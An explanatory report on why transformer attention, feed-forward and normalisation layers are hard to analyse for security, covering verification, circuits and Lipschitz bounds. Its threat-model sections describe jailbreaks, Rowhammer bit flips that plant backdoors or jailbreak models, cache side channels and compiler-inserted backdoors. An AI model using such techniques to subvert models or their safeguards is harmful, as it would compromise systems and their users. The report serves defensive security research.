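# Transformer architecture vulnerabilities: why interdependent attention and feed-forward components make security analysis hard

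## What does a transformer compute, and what is an architectural vulnerability?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, by alternating two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the sequence, and feed-forward layers transform it at each position separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it now underlies chatbots, coding agents, image classifiers and many scientific models. To learn how an attacker could make a system fail, an analyst usually examines its parts one at a time. This method works poorly on transformers, because each layer operates on the combined output of all the layers before it.

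### One token through one block

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the last token of "the boat reached the bank", the model looks up a vector for "bank" in a table called the embedding. That vector has 512 entries in Vaswani and colleagues' 2017 model and 2,880 in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every attention and feed-forward layer adds its output. To represent the order of the tokens, the 2017 model adds a second vector, made of sines and cosines of the position, to the token's vector. Many newer models, including gpt-oss-120b, instead rotate some of the vectors inside attention by an angle that depends on position.

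Attention comes first. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices of trained weights, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The score between "bank" and "boat" is the dot product of the query at "bank" with the key at "boat" (multiply the two vectors entry by entry, then add up). The head computes such a score for every position that "bank" may draw on. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, so that they become positive weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 turn into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's result at "bank" is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For all positions at once:

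Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are matrices that hold the queries, keys and values, one row per position. Kᵀ is K with rows and columns exchanged, so QKᵀ contains the score of every pair of positions, and the softmax acts on each row. The number d is the number of entries in each query or key. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because the dot product of two random vectors with d entries each, all independent with mean 0 and variance 1, has variance d. They suspected that without the division, large scores would push the softmax into regions where its gradient almost vanishes, which hampers training.

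An attention layer runs many heads in parallel. The 2017 model has eight with d = 64, and gpt-oss-120b has 64 query heads of the same size, with each group of eight sharing one set of keys and values. An output matrix then maps the heads' concatenated results back to the width of the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding the heads' outputs to the stream separately. The layer's contribution is therefore a sum over heads, even if each head's attention weights depend on the input in complicated ways.

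The feed-forward layer then acts on the updated vector at "bank", without reference to any other position:

FFN(x) = W₂ f(W₁x)

Here x is the vector at one position, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of trained weights, and f is a non-linear function. In the 2017 model, W₁ expands x from 512 entries to 2,048, f sets the negative entries to zero, and W₂ reduces the result to 512 entries. That model also adds a constant vector after each multiplication. Newer models keep this basic structure but make it more complicated. In gpt-oss-120b, f is a gated function that multiplies two different projections of x together, and each feed-forward layer consists of 128 separate networks, called experts, from which a small router selects four per token. These layers hold 114.71 billion of the model's 116.83 billion weights, while attention holds 0.96 billion. A randomly corrupted weight will therefore almost certainly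 be in a feed-forward layer, though the count alone does not measure how much any single weight matters.

One operation remains. Layer normalisation, which dates from *Layer Normalization* (2016), keeps the numbers in the residual stream within a workable range. The survey *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives it in essentially this form:

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + τ) + βᵢ

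The index i runs over the entries of x, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of those entries, τ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. Since μ and σ² are computed from the whole vector, changing one entry alters every entry of the result. Many current models use a simpler variant from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which leaves out the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries, so each entry of the result still depends on all the entries of x.

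Vaswani and colleagues normalise after each addition to the stream. Most recent language models normalise before each layer instead. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a comparison of small language models, writes the newer arrangement as two updates, which in the notation used here are:

u = x + Attn(N(x))

x′ = u + FFN(N(u))

N is the normalisation, Attn is the attention layer including all its heads, x is the residual stream on entry to the block, u is its value after attention, and x′ is its value on exit. Only Attn takes in vectors from other positions. The model card for gpt-oss-120b specifies 36 such blocks. After the last block, an output matrix turns the stream into one score, or logit, for each of 201,088 possible tokens, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

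At any depth, the residual stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that each contribution stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. This description is less exact for the 2017 arrangement, where normalisation after every addition also rescales what earlier layers contributed.

### Classifiers, image models and text generators

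Three families of model use this block, and security results for one family do not automatically carry over to another.

An encoder classifier, such as a sentiment classifier derived from the language model BERT, takes in a whole sentence and returns a label. Each position can use information from every other position, both left and right. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes such a model as a chain of functions in which attention and feed-forward steps repeat N times, then a pooling step condenses the vectors at all positions into one score per label. Mathematicians find this family of models the most convenient to work with because the input has a fixed size and it is clear what counts as an error.

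Vision transformers are also encoders. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes how the standard version cuts an image into patches, maps each patch to a vector, and adds position information and an extra classification token. The model predicts the label from that token's final vector. The difference from text models that matters for security is the input. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness very slightly, but can only replace a word or leave it unchanged.

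Decoder language models generate text one token at a time and feed each new token back in as input. They mask later positions by setting their attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those positions zero weight. The well-known chatbots are decoder models. Their output is open-ended, so someone has to define what counts as a failure before anyone can measure or prove anything about it.

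Current decoders also differ from the textbook block. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 59 model releases from 14 lineages and finds growing use of hybrids, which use softmax attention in some layers and more efficient mechanisms in others. One such mechanism is linear attention, which compresses past tokens into a fixed-size state instead of keeping a key and value for each one. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers, so a theorem about softmax attention applies only to the other 24. But Tan and colleagues find that the high-performing open models still retrieve individual tokens explicitly, so softmax attention remains worth studying.

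### Where a weakness can come from

A working model consists of a design, the weights (numbers set by training), and the software and hardware that carry out the arithmetic. A weakness can come from any of these. If it would reliably return after the same design was trained again from a new random start, it is architectural. If it would disappear or turn up somewhere else after that retraining, it is a learned flaw, a property of those particular weights. If it would vanish when a different, correct program ran the same weights on different hardware, it is an implementation flaw.

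Softmax gives every visible token an attention weight above zero, whatever the model's parameters. Because of this architectural property, text that an attacker slips into the context always contributes something to the weighted sum. Whether that contribution does harm depends on training. Designers can change the property, as OpenAI did in gpt-oss by adding a learned term to the softmax denominator, which lets an attention head give every token almost no weight.

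Researchers do not always agree on what counts as architectural. *Model Medicine* (2026) reports an ablation experiment, which removes or replaces a component's output to see what the model does without it. Ablating the first feed-forward layer of a Llama model changed a logit difference by −17.6, far more than ablating any other component, and by −17.4 in the instruction-tuned version. In a Qwen model, the first attention layer had the comparable role (−18.3 before tuning, −18.1 after). A Gemma model had no such single point. *Model Medicine* calls these dependencies architectural because they survive tuning. That inference seems too quick, because instruction tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only modestly, so a learned dependency would survive it as well. All three models are also decoders with the same general design, yet the critical layer differs between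 Llama and Qwen, and Gemma has none. Small differences in design might explain this, but so might differences in training. Comparing several models trained from scratch on one design would help to settle the question.

The word "architectural" is also used for a kind of sabotage. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) surveys backdoors that a saboteur builds into a network's structure instead of its weights. One of them, ImpNet, uses a compromised compiler, which inserts a hidden trigger detector while translating the model into machine code. The model's accuracy on ordinary inputs stays the same. Such a backdoor is sabotage of a particular copy of the model, whereas an architectural vulnerability, as the term is used here, is part of the design even when nobody has tampered with it.

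Bugs in the libraries that load model files are outside the scope of this report. If a malicious file can run code on the computer that opens it, the flaw would be just as serious if the file held a spreadsheet. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to traditional cybersecurity. Hardware faults are partly within scope. A flipped bit in memory is a hardware event, but its effect on the model's answers depends on the weights and on how the layers pass the error along.

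### Three kinds of attacker

The most familiar attacker changes only the model's input. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model err. Vassilev and colleagues describe cases in which altered images made driving systems swerve into the opposite lane or mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. With text, the attacker may swap words for synonyms or append a string of odd characters. Attacks on chatbots often use larger changes, and a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, can run to several pages. Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute which change does the most damage, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and read the replies. Vassilev and colleagues justify studying white-box attacks as a test against the worst case, but white-box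 access is also the ordinary case for a model whose weights anyone can download.

A different attacker corrupts the stored weights. Memory chips store each weight as binary digits, or bits. Rowhammer, a technique that accesses one row of a chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows change, can flip some of them. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) describes how researchers have used Rowhammer to degrade neural networks, plant a backdoor with a single flip and jailbreak language models in the memory of graphics processors. Every query reads the damaged weight, so every user is exposed. The paper's own experiments instead flip bits in the cache of keys and values that a server keeps for a shared opening passage, so the damage reaches only requests that begin with that passage. These experiments injected the flips by software. The maintainers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving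 models, received the team's report of the problem in April 2026 but declined the proposed patch because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. For many attacks of this type, the harm from a flipped bit is easy to demonstrate, but it is much less certain that an attacker could flip the bit in practice.

The third attacker observes the system without changing it. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), an eavesdropper infers the topic of a chatbot conversation from the sizes and timing of encrypted network packets. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) reconstructs the output of a model on a local computer from traces in the processor's cache. Such leaks mostly come from the serving software. One cause is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them in a single step. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) explains that the time this takes depends on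 how many drafted tokens the large model accepts. The model's architecture can also contribute. When a router sends tokens to different experts, the pattern of memory use varies with the text, and *Detokenization Leaks* notes that earlier attacks exploited this variation.

An attacker who poisons the training data fits none of these descriptions, though Vassilev and colleagues list control of training data among the capabilities an adversary may have. Such an attack leaves a learned flaw in the weights that the attacker intended.

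### What a security analysis would have to deliver

Researchers are best at finding weaknesses, because one successful attack is enough to prove that a weakness exists. If they search and find none, they have shown little, since a cleverer attacker may try something else.

Locating the cause is harder, and the official catalogues give little help. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a standard list of weakness types in software and hardware. In its entry for adversarial perturbations, *CWE-1039*, MITRE attributes them to inadequate training data and insufficient testing, which would make them learned flaws, and names no model component. It asks analysts to analyse the root cause carefully, and concedes that this part of the list lacks detailed categories, perhaps because too few researchers have worked on classifying such weaknesses.

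In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), researchers injected 5,000 faults into each of several models and compared the activations at every layer with those of a clean run to identify the component each fault had struck. Layer normalisation was the least vulnerable, generally scoring below 0.02 on the study's measure, and the output matrix was more vulnerable. These results help engineers decide which components to protect from accidental faults. They are less informative about attackers, who choose which bit to corrupt, and they show where an error entered but not why the rest of the network failed to absorb it.

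The last task is to bound the damage. For an encoder classifier f, the property that Liu and colleagues set out to prove is this. Let X be the matrix of word vectors for a sentence, with row Xᵢ for word i, and let D be the set of words that the attacker may alter. Then for every altered matrix X′ that satisfies

‖X′ᵢ − Xᵢ‖ ≤ ε for each i in D,

and that equals X in all other rows, f(X′) must give its highest score to the same label as f(X). The double bars measure distance and ε is the size of the permitted change. The largest ε for which a proof succeeds is the certified radius of that sentence. Such a guarantee covers infinitely many altered inputs at once, including any synonym whose vector lies within the radius, which no amount of testing could do. It also has narrow limits: it concerns one sentence, one model and one definition of a small change. For corrupted weights the corresponding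 bound would state how much a given number of flipped bits can alter the output, and for an observer, how much a trace can reveal.

Many cryptographic algorithms have security proofs that hold under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues write that no information-theoretic security proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that engineers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work. To justify a transformer's defences more rigorously, an analyst has to follow a change from the input, or from a damaged weight, through every later layer to the output.

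## Why can attention and feed-forward layers not be analysed one at a time?

Following a change from layer to layer would be easy if every layer multiplied its input by fixed numbers. An analyst could work out once what each layer does to a change and then combine the results. Ordinary feed-forward networks come fairly close to this. They alternate multiplication by fixed weights with functions that act on one number at a time, and by 2020 researchers had several methods for proving things about them. None of those methods could handle transformers. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first one that could, and identified two properties of attention that had made the problem hard, cross-nonlinearity and cross-position dependency. Normalisation and the residual stream add further difficulties.

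### Attention multiplies quantities that both change

Cross-nonlinearity is the multiplication or division of two quantities that both change with the input. An attention head does this three times. It multiplies queries by keys, divides each exponentiated score by the total in the softmax, and multiplies the resulting weights by the values. In a basic feed-forward layer, every multiplication is by a trained weight, which is the same for every input.

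The difference shows up even in a single product. Suppose an attention weight is 0.5 and the value it multiplies is 2, so the result is 1. Raising the weight to 0.6 adds 0.2. Raising the value to 3 instead adds 0.5. Doing both adds 0.8, which is 0.1 more than the two separate effects together. In general,

(a + Δa)(b + Δb) − ab = aΔb + bΔa + ΔaΔb

where Δa and Δb are the changes in the two factors. The last term appears only when both factors change, so a test that varies one at a time never reveals it. The other terms are awkward too, because the effect of changing a depends on the current size of b. Shi and colleagues had to work out new bounds for such products. The gated feed-forward layers in gpt-oss contain such products too.

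An attention head multiplies the weight it gives a token by that token's effect on the prediction, and this can also produce errors that belong to neither factor. Elhage and colleagues found such errors in language models with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers. In these models, a head's query and key matrices determine how much weight each earlier token gets, and its value and output matrices determine how that token then affects the prediction. Suppose a head has learned that "keep … in" often continues with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". In both cases it puts its weight on "keep", and for a given weight "keep" always has the same effect on the prediction. The head therefore raises both "mind" and "bay" after either phrase, which also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The error comes from splitting a relation among three tokens into two relations between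 pairs, not from a fault in either pair of matrices.

### One token's weight depends on the others

A recurrent network, the older design for processing text, computes its output at each position from the current token and a state carried over from the previous position. An attention head draws directly on many positions at once. This cross-position dependency requires a lot of computation. An encoder that processes 1,000 tokens computes a million scores in every head. According to Shi and colleagues, earlier proof methods would have needed a lot of time and memory to track all these dependencies. Their method avoids part of this work by using a less demanding procedure inside attention layers.

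The softmax makes the positions even more dependent on each other, because the weights must sum to one. With the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first token had a weight of 0.67. If an attacker edits the third token so that its score rises to 2, the weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The first token loses more than a third of its weight, even though the attacker did not edit it. An analyst therefore cannot say how much one token will affect the output without knowing which other tokens might be in the context.

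A feed-forward layer's output at one position also depends on other positions, because attention has already mixed information from them into the vector the layer receives. Testing the layer only on vectors that usually occur at that position may therefore miss the effect of a hostile paragraph much earlier in the text.

### Normalisation puts every component on a shared scale

Through normalisation, almost every component affects almost every later one. Root-mean-square normalisation, without its learned scale, divides each entry of a vector by the root mean square of all the entries. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has a root mean square of 1, so it passes through unchanged. If an attention head adds 4 to the first entry, the root mean square rises to √7, or about 2.65. The other three entries then reach the next layer as 0.38 instead of 1, although the head added nothing to them.

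Researchers often avoid this problem by treating the normalisation scale as a constant. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the resulting error in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model with 12 blocks of 12 attention heads each. For every head, the paper calculated how much the logit of the correct next token changes when the head's output is subtracted from the final residual stream, once with the scale recomputed and once with the old scale held fixed. Over 1,000 text sequences, the two results differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect, which is the one with the scale recomputed. This error comes from the last normalisation step alone, because the comparison involves no earlier one.

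The team then removed normalisation by replacing the varying scales with constants, one step at a time, while continuing to train the model so that it could adjust. The error fell to zero, as expected from the algebra. But attribution patching, a different shortcut that estimates a component's importance from gradients, did not become significantly more accurate. One would expect this if normalisation is only one of several things that couple the components.

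Removing normalisation can have little effect on prediction loss. The loss rose by about 0.03 in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports an increase of 0.0087 after replacing all 25 normalisation steps in a model of GPT-2's scale. But on a broader collection of text, Baroni and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL without normalisation had a mean loss of 130, against 2.4 for the original, while the median hardly changed. A very small number of sequences caused the difference, which disappeared when the team filtered out sequences with tokens that never occurred in the text used for the extra training. Normalisation may have been limiting extreme values. These failures are a minor defect for most users, but an attacker would look for the sequences that cause them.

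### Later layers work on the sum of earlier ones

The residual stream that enters a layer is a single vector, which doesn't show what each earlier layer contributed. The contributions also overlap. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the entries of the stream by about 100 to 1, so each neuron cannot have its own entry. Some heads and neurons also appear to delete what earlier ones wrote. When engineers test a late layer on typical inputs, they are therefore testing it together with the typical behaviour of all the layers before it.

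*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) counts the direct connections in a model with two blocks. The first attention layer receives only the embedding, the feed-forward layer after it receives two contributions, and so on up to the output, which receives five, for a total of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 connections. The same sum for 12 blocks is 325.

Through these connections, an earlier head's output can alter the queries, keys or values of a head in a later layer, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. If it alters the values, it changes what the later head moves, and the pair acts like one "virtual" head whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns. If it alters the queries or keys, it changes where the later head attends, and no single head is equivalent to the pair.

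The best-known product of K-composition is the induction head, which continues text that has occurred before. Suppose "Priya Nair" appears in a passage and "Priya" appears again later. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the vector at "Nair" includes information about "Priya". At the second "Priya", a head in the next layer produces a query that matches this information. This second head attends to "Nair" and makes it more likely as the next token. Someone who studied the first head by itself would see only that it copies information between neighbouring tokens, and would misunderstand what it is for.

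Gradients, which measure how fast the output changes for a tiny change in the input, can hide the connection too. The softmax has a slope of 0.25 when two tokens have equal weights, but only about 0.01 once a head puts 0.99 of its weight on one of them. A gradient-based measure of importance would then give a low score to the key at "Nair" and to the earlier "Priya" that made the key match. Elhage and colleagues worked out this mechanism in a model with only two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and even there they initially underestimated the interdependence because a software bug had distorted their diagram of which heads combine. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

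### A two-token example

A toy model with one head and one neuron is enough to hide a weakness. The head covers two tokens that have equal scores and values of 1 and 0. Each gets a weight of 0.5, so the head's output h is 0.5. A feed-forward neuron then takes in h, and the output matrix multiplies its result by 40:

y = 40 × ReLU(h − 0.6)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Since 0.5 is less than 0.6, the neuron is off and y is 0.

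An attacker now adds 0.5 to the score of the token whose value is 1. That token's weight, and so the head's output, rises to e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1), or about 0.622. This raises y to 40 × 0.022, or about 0.9.

| Increase in one score | Head's output h | Final output y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.562 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.599 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 5.2 |

An analyst who studies only the head finds nothing unusual and has no reason to treat 0.6 as a special number. The head's slope at the clean input is 0.25, so raising the score by 0.5 should add 0.125 to the output, and it actually adds 0.122.

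Studying only the neuron at the clean input is no more informative, because its output and gradient are both zero and removing it changes nothing. These measurements would be the same if the multiplier were 4,000 instead of 40. Combining the two local analyses also gives zero, because the chain rule multiplies the slopes, and 0.25 × 0 × 40 = 0. The effect begins only when the score has risen by about 0.405.

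An analyst who reads the weights would notice the 40, but it is dangerous only if h can exceed 0.6, which depends on attention. The first approach misses this weakness, while assuming the worst about each part separately greatly exaggerates it. A weighted average of 1 and 0 can be as high as 1, so the analyst would conclude that y could reach 16, about 18 times what an attacker limited to an increase of 0.5 can achieve.

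The example is contrived, because its threshold sits just above the clean value. Many current models also replace ReLU with smoother functions, whose gradients can be very small without being exactly zero. But security researchers know the general problem well. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) point out in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* that when an attack fails because the gradient is uninformative, this does not show that the classifier is secure. In their tests on small photographs, a large vision transformer still classified 56.3% of images correctly after an attack that took one step along the gradient at the clean image, but none after a stronger attack that recomputed the gradient at each of many steps. The gap does not prove that inactive neurons were responsible, but it shows that the gradient at the clean input can be a poor guide to a model's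 robustness.

### Counting the routes

A change can reach a model's output by many routes, because at each attention or feed-forward layer its contribution can either pass through the layer or skip it by staying in the residual stream. A model with 12 blocks, each with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer, has 24 such layers and therefore 2^24 routes, or about 17 million. If every block has 12 heads and the analyst counts them separately, there are 13 options at the attention layer (one of the heads, or none) and two at the feed-forward layer. That makes 26 combinations per block and 26^12 routes through the whole model, about 10^17. Even this count ignores the choice of positions through which information can travel. The 36 blocks of gpt-oss-120b give 2^72 routes, about 5 × 10^21, even when each layer is counted as a single unit.

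Elhage and colleagues split a model's output exactly among the routes through it, but only under strict conditions. They take a model without feed-forward layers, run it once to record all its attention weights, then run it again with those weights fixed. This makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens, so the product of all the layers can be multiplied out into a sum with one term per route. They also leave out normalisation, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise describes the additive view of the residual stream as an approximation that omits it.

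An attacker's input contains new tokens, which change the attention weights and the normalisation scales. The values recorded for one input then no longer apply, so an audit of the routes for that input does not carry over to another.

Feed-forward layers create a deeper difficulty. Suppose two heads each supply 0.4 to a neuron with a threshold of 0.6. Either head alone leaves the neuron off, but together they produce an output of 0.2. There is no uniquely correct way to divide that 0.2 between the heads. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) proposes one rule. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one and adds up the gradient along each path through the network, so that the contributions of all paths sum exactly to the change in output.

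Their smallest example computes a + b − ab, where a affects the output both directly and through a hidden neuron. For some inputs, the two effects cancel. An analysis of a alone would then rate it as unimportant, even though it is active and each path on its own is strong. In a vision transformer, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues found that the interactions between heads in different layers changed sign from one input to another, so a pair of heads that helps the right answer on one image may count against it on another.

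### Do most routes matter?

Some evidence suggests that nearly all of these routes contribute very little, which would make their number a minor problem. When Elhage and colleagues removed the contribution of virtual heads from a two-layer model, its predictions became only slightly worse, though they suspect that such heads matter more in larger models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into simple parts, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, the model needed only 205 of them, or 2.1%, at any one position. The parts in attention layers typically spanned several heads, which suggests that a single head is often the wrong unit to study.

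Research on circuits supports the same conclusion. A circuit is a small set of components that accounts for a particular behaviour, such as working out who receives a gift in a sentence. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, searched for circuits in five language models on six tasks. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the most important 10% of attention heads and feed-forward layers. Components that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 88.6% of each example's selection. On five of the six tasks, removing these shared components clearly harmed performance more than removing the same number of others at random.

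This supports the view that a few components account for most of a model's performance, but it does not isolate the mechanism behind any one behaviour. Removing the circuit for a different task reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The circuits also depended heavily on the search method. On an overlap scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), circuits that two methods found for the same task scored 0.23, while circuits that one method found for two different tasks scored 0.56.

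A more basic limitation for security is that these results describe inputs the researchers sampled, whereas an attacker searches for unusual ones. In the two-token example, any method that measured importance at the clean input would leave the neuron out of the circuit. Something similar may happen in real models. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published circuits by replacing the contributions of everything outside the circuit with those from another sentence of the same type, for a million pairs of inputs per task. The circuit for the gift task, in GPT-2 Small, often gave very different predictions from the full model, and many of the worst cases involved a romantic gift, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may lie dormant until such words appear. A circuit for choosing a later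 year did much better, with the same top prediction as the full model even in its ten worst cases.

The parts that Bushnaq and colleagues classed as unneeded were not always safe to ignore either. Removing one of two parts that cancel each other can do harm even when removing both does not, so the team tested many combinations. An optimiser chose which of the unneeded parts to remove and to what degree, and the team measured how far the output moved from the original, with 0 meaning identical. The difference was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 25 after 160. This experiment and the one by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso both show that a component can look unimportant in one set of tests and matter in another. Neither shows that real attacks work by activating dormant components, since the first altered the model's parts rather than its input and the second used ordinary sentences.

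An analyst who leaves a component out of a security analysis needs a proof that it stays unimportant for every input the attacker may use. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtained such proofs for small image classifiers, none of them transformers. Of the circuits they found by testing sampled inputs, only 9.5% to 46.5%, depending on the dataset, stayed close to the full model throughout a small region around those inputs. When they required a proof at every step of the search, all the circuits stayed close throughout the region and were only slightly larger. The search with proofs took about 50 minutes per circuit on one set of small photographs, compared with a quarter of a second without them.

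## How much can a small change in the input grow inside the model?

A proof that covers every input an attacker may use does not have to trace routes through the model. It can rest on a single number, the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. For a function f, it is the smallest L for which

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. This is the global constant. The local constant at x is the same factor for extremely small changes around x. It equals the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of all the partial derivatives of f at x, where the norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector.

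A small Lipschitz constant L would guarantee that small changes in the input leave a classifier's label unchanged. A change of size ε in the input moves the vector of scores by at most Lε, which narrows the gap between any two scores by at most √2 Lε. If the highest score leads the next one by m, the label therefore stays the same as long as ε is below m / (√2 L). With a lead of 1, this guarantee covers changes up to about 0.35 when L = 2, but only up to about 0.00035 when L = 2,000.

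The local constant at a single input does not limit how much the output can change once the input moves. In the earlier two-token example, the constant is 0 at the clean input but 40 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 9.6 just past the neuron's threshold. Since 9.6 is its largest value anywhere, raising the score by 0.5 can raise y by at most 0.5 × 9.6 = 4.8. This bound is much closer to the actual increase of 0.9 than the earlier worst-case figure of 16.

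### Attention has no finite global constant

Every operation in a basic feed-forward layer has a finite Lipschitz constant, so the whole layer has one too (*The Transformer Cookbook*, 2025). Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021) that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, using an argument that works even when each token is a single number.

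Take three tokens with values x₁ = 0, x₂ = s and x₃ = −s, and let each token serve as its own query, key and value. At the first position all three scores are 0, so each token gets a weight of 1/3 and the output is 0. Now raise x₁ by a tiny amount δ. The first token's own value adds δ/3 to the output. The scores of the other two tokens become sδ and −sδ, so the weight of the second rises by about sδ/3 and that of the third falls by as much. Multiplied by their values, s and −s, these shifts each add s²δ/3. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is therefore

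∂f₁/∂x₁ = 2s²/3 + 1/3

This is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Since s can be arbitrarily large, no finite L works. The square comes from cross-nonlinearity, because s affects the output through both the scores and the values. The term 2s²/3 is the variance of the three tokens under their attention weights. Kim and colleagues show that a variance of this kind also appears with more tokens and longer vectors, and that adding constant vectors to the queries and keys does not remove the problem.

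An unlimited slope can still do only limited damage, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest value. With s = 10, raising x₁ from 0 to 0.1 moves the output to about 5.8, which is 58 times the change in the input. Raising x₁ to 1 moves the output only to about 10.

Real inputs are always bounded, as Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, and attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs. But Kim and colleagues warn that this constant can still be too large to be useful, and that the range of inputs to each layer depends on the weights of the layers before it. They proposed a variant called L2 attention, which has a finite constant even when inputs are unbounded.

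### Tokens of limited size

How large is the constant if no token vector is longer than R? Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for a single head and n tokens it is at most

√3 ‖W_V‖ √( ‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n )

W_V is the value matrix, and A combines the query and key matrices, including the division by √d. For large n, the bound grows with the square root of n. For the three-token example with s = 10, the bound is about 625. The actual local constant there is about 67, but the bound has to hold for every arrangement of three tokens of that size.

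The square root arises when all n positions put their weight on the same token. Changing that token by δ then moves each of the n outputs by δ, and the combined length of these moves is √n δ. Castin and colleagues also proved that some inputs reach this rate as long as n stays below a limit, which for BERT and GPT-2 is at least e^200, or about 10^87 tokens. For some other inputs, the local constant doesn't grow with length. For example, it is always 1 if the same token is repeated n times and W_V leaves vectors unchanged.

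To see where ordinary text falls between these extremes, the team measured the local constants of attention layers on extracts of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news stories. In BERT, and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the constant grew roughly with n^(1/4). It grew with √n on inputs the team constructed so that all tokens but one were identical. In BERT the constructed tokens were about as large as real ones, but in the random GPT-2 they had to be almost four times as large to produce this growth.

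In the trained GPT-2, by contrast, the constant could grow even faster than √n on ordinary text. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed R, because the average size of the tokens in this model changed with the length of the text. Castin and colleagues attribute this change to the position vectors that GPT-2 learns in training.

For a security tester, the difference between n^(1/4) and √n matters more as inputs get longer. If both rates continued to hold, going from 100 tokens to 10,000 would multiply the typical constant by about 3 and the worst one by 10. Testing more samples of ordinary text would not reveal this worst-case growth, and a search might also miss it. When Castin and colleagues searched for sensitive inputs by following the gradient of the local constant, they got poor results and had to construct the inputs from the theory instead. They fed these inputs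 as vectors directly into one attention layer, so the experiment does not show whether any sentence would produce such vectors or whether they would change the model's final answer.

An average can also overstate how much errors typically grow. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*, simulated rounding errors in small 40-layer transformers with random weights, using 5,000 random draws. The mean error grew almost exponentially with depth, but the median was orders of magnitude lower because rare cases accounted for most of the mean.

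### What normalisation contributes

In practice, normalisation keeps R, the maximum token length, finite. Before the learned scale and shift, a normalised vector with w entries has a length of at most √w, however large the residual stream becomes. For GPT-2's 768 entries that is 27.7, the same token size that Castin and colleagues report for the model with random weights. The bound on how much a change can grow is still large, because it increases with R², which here equals the model's width.

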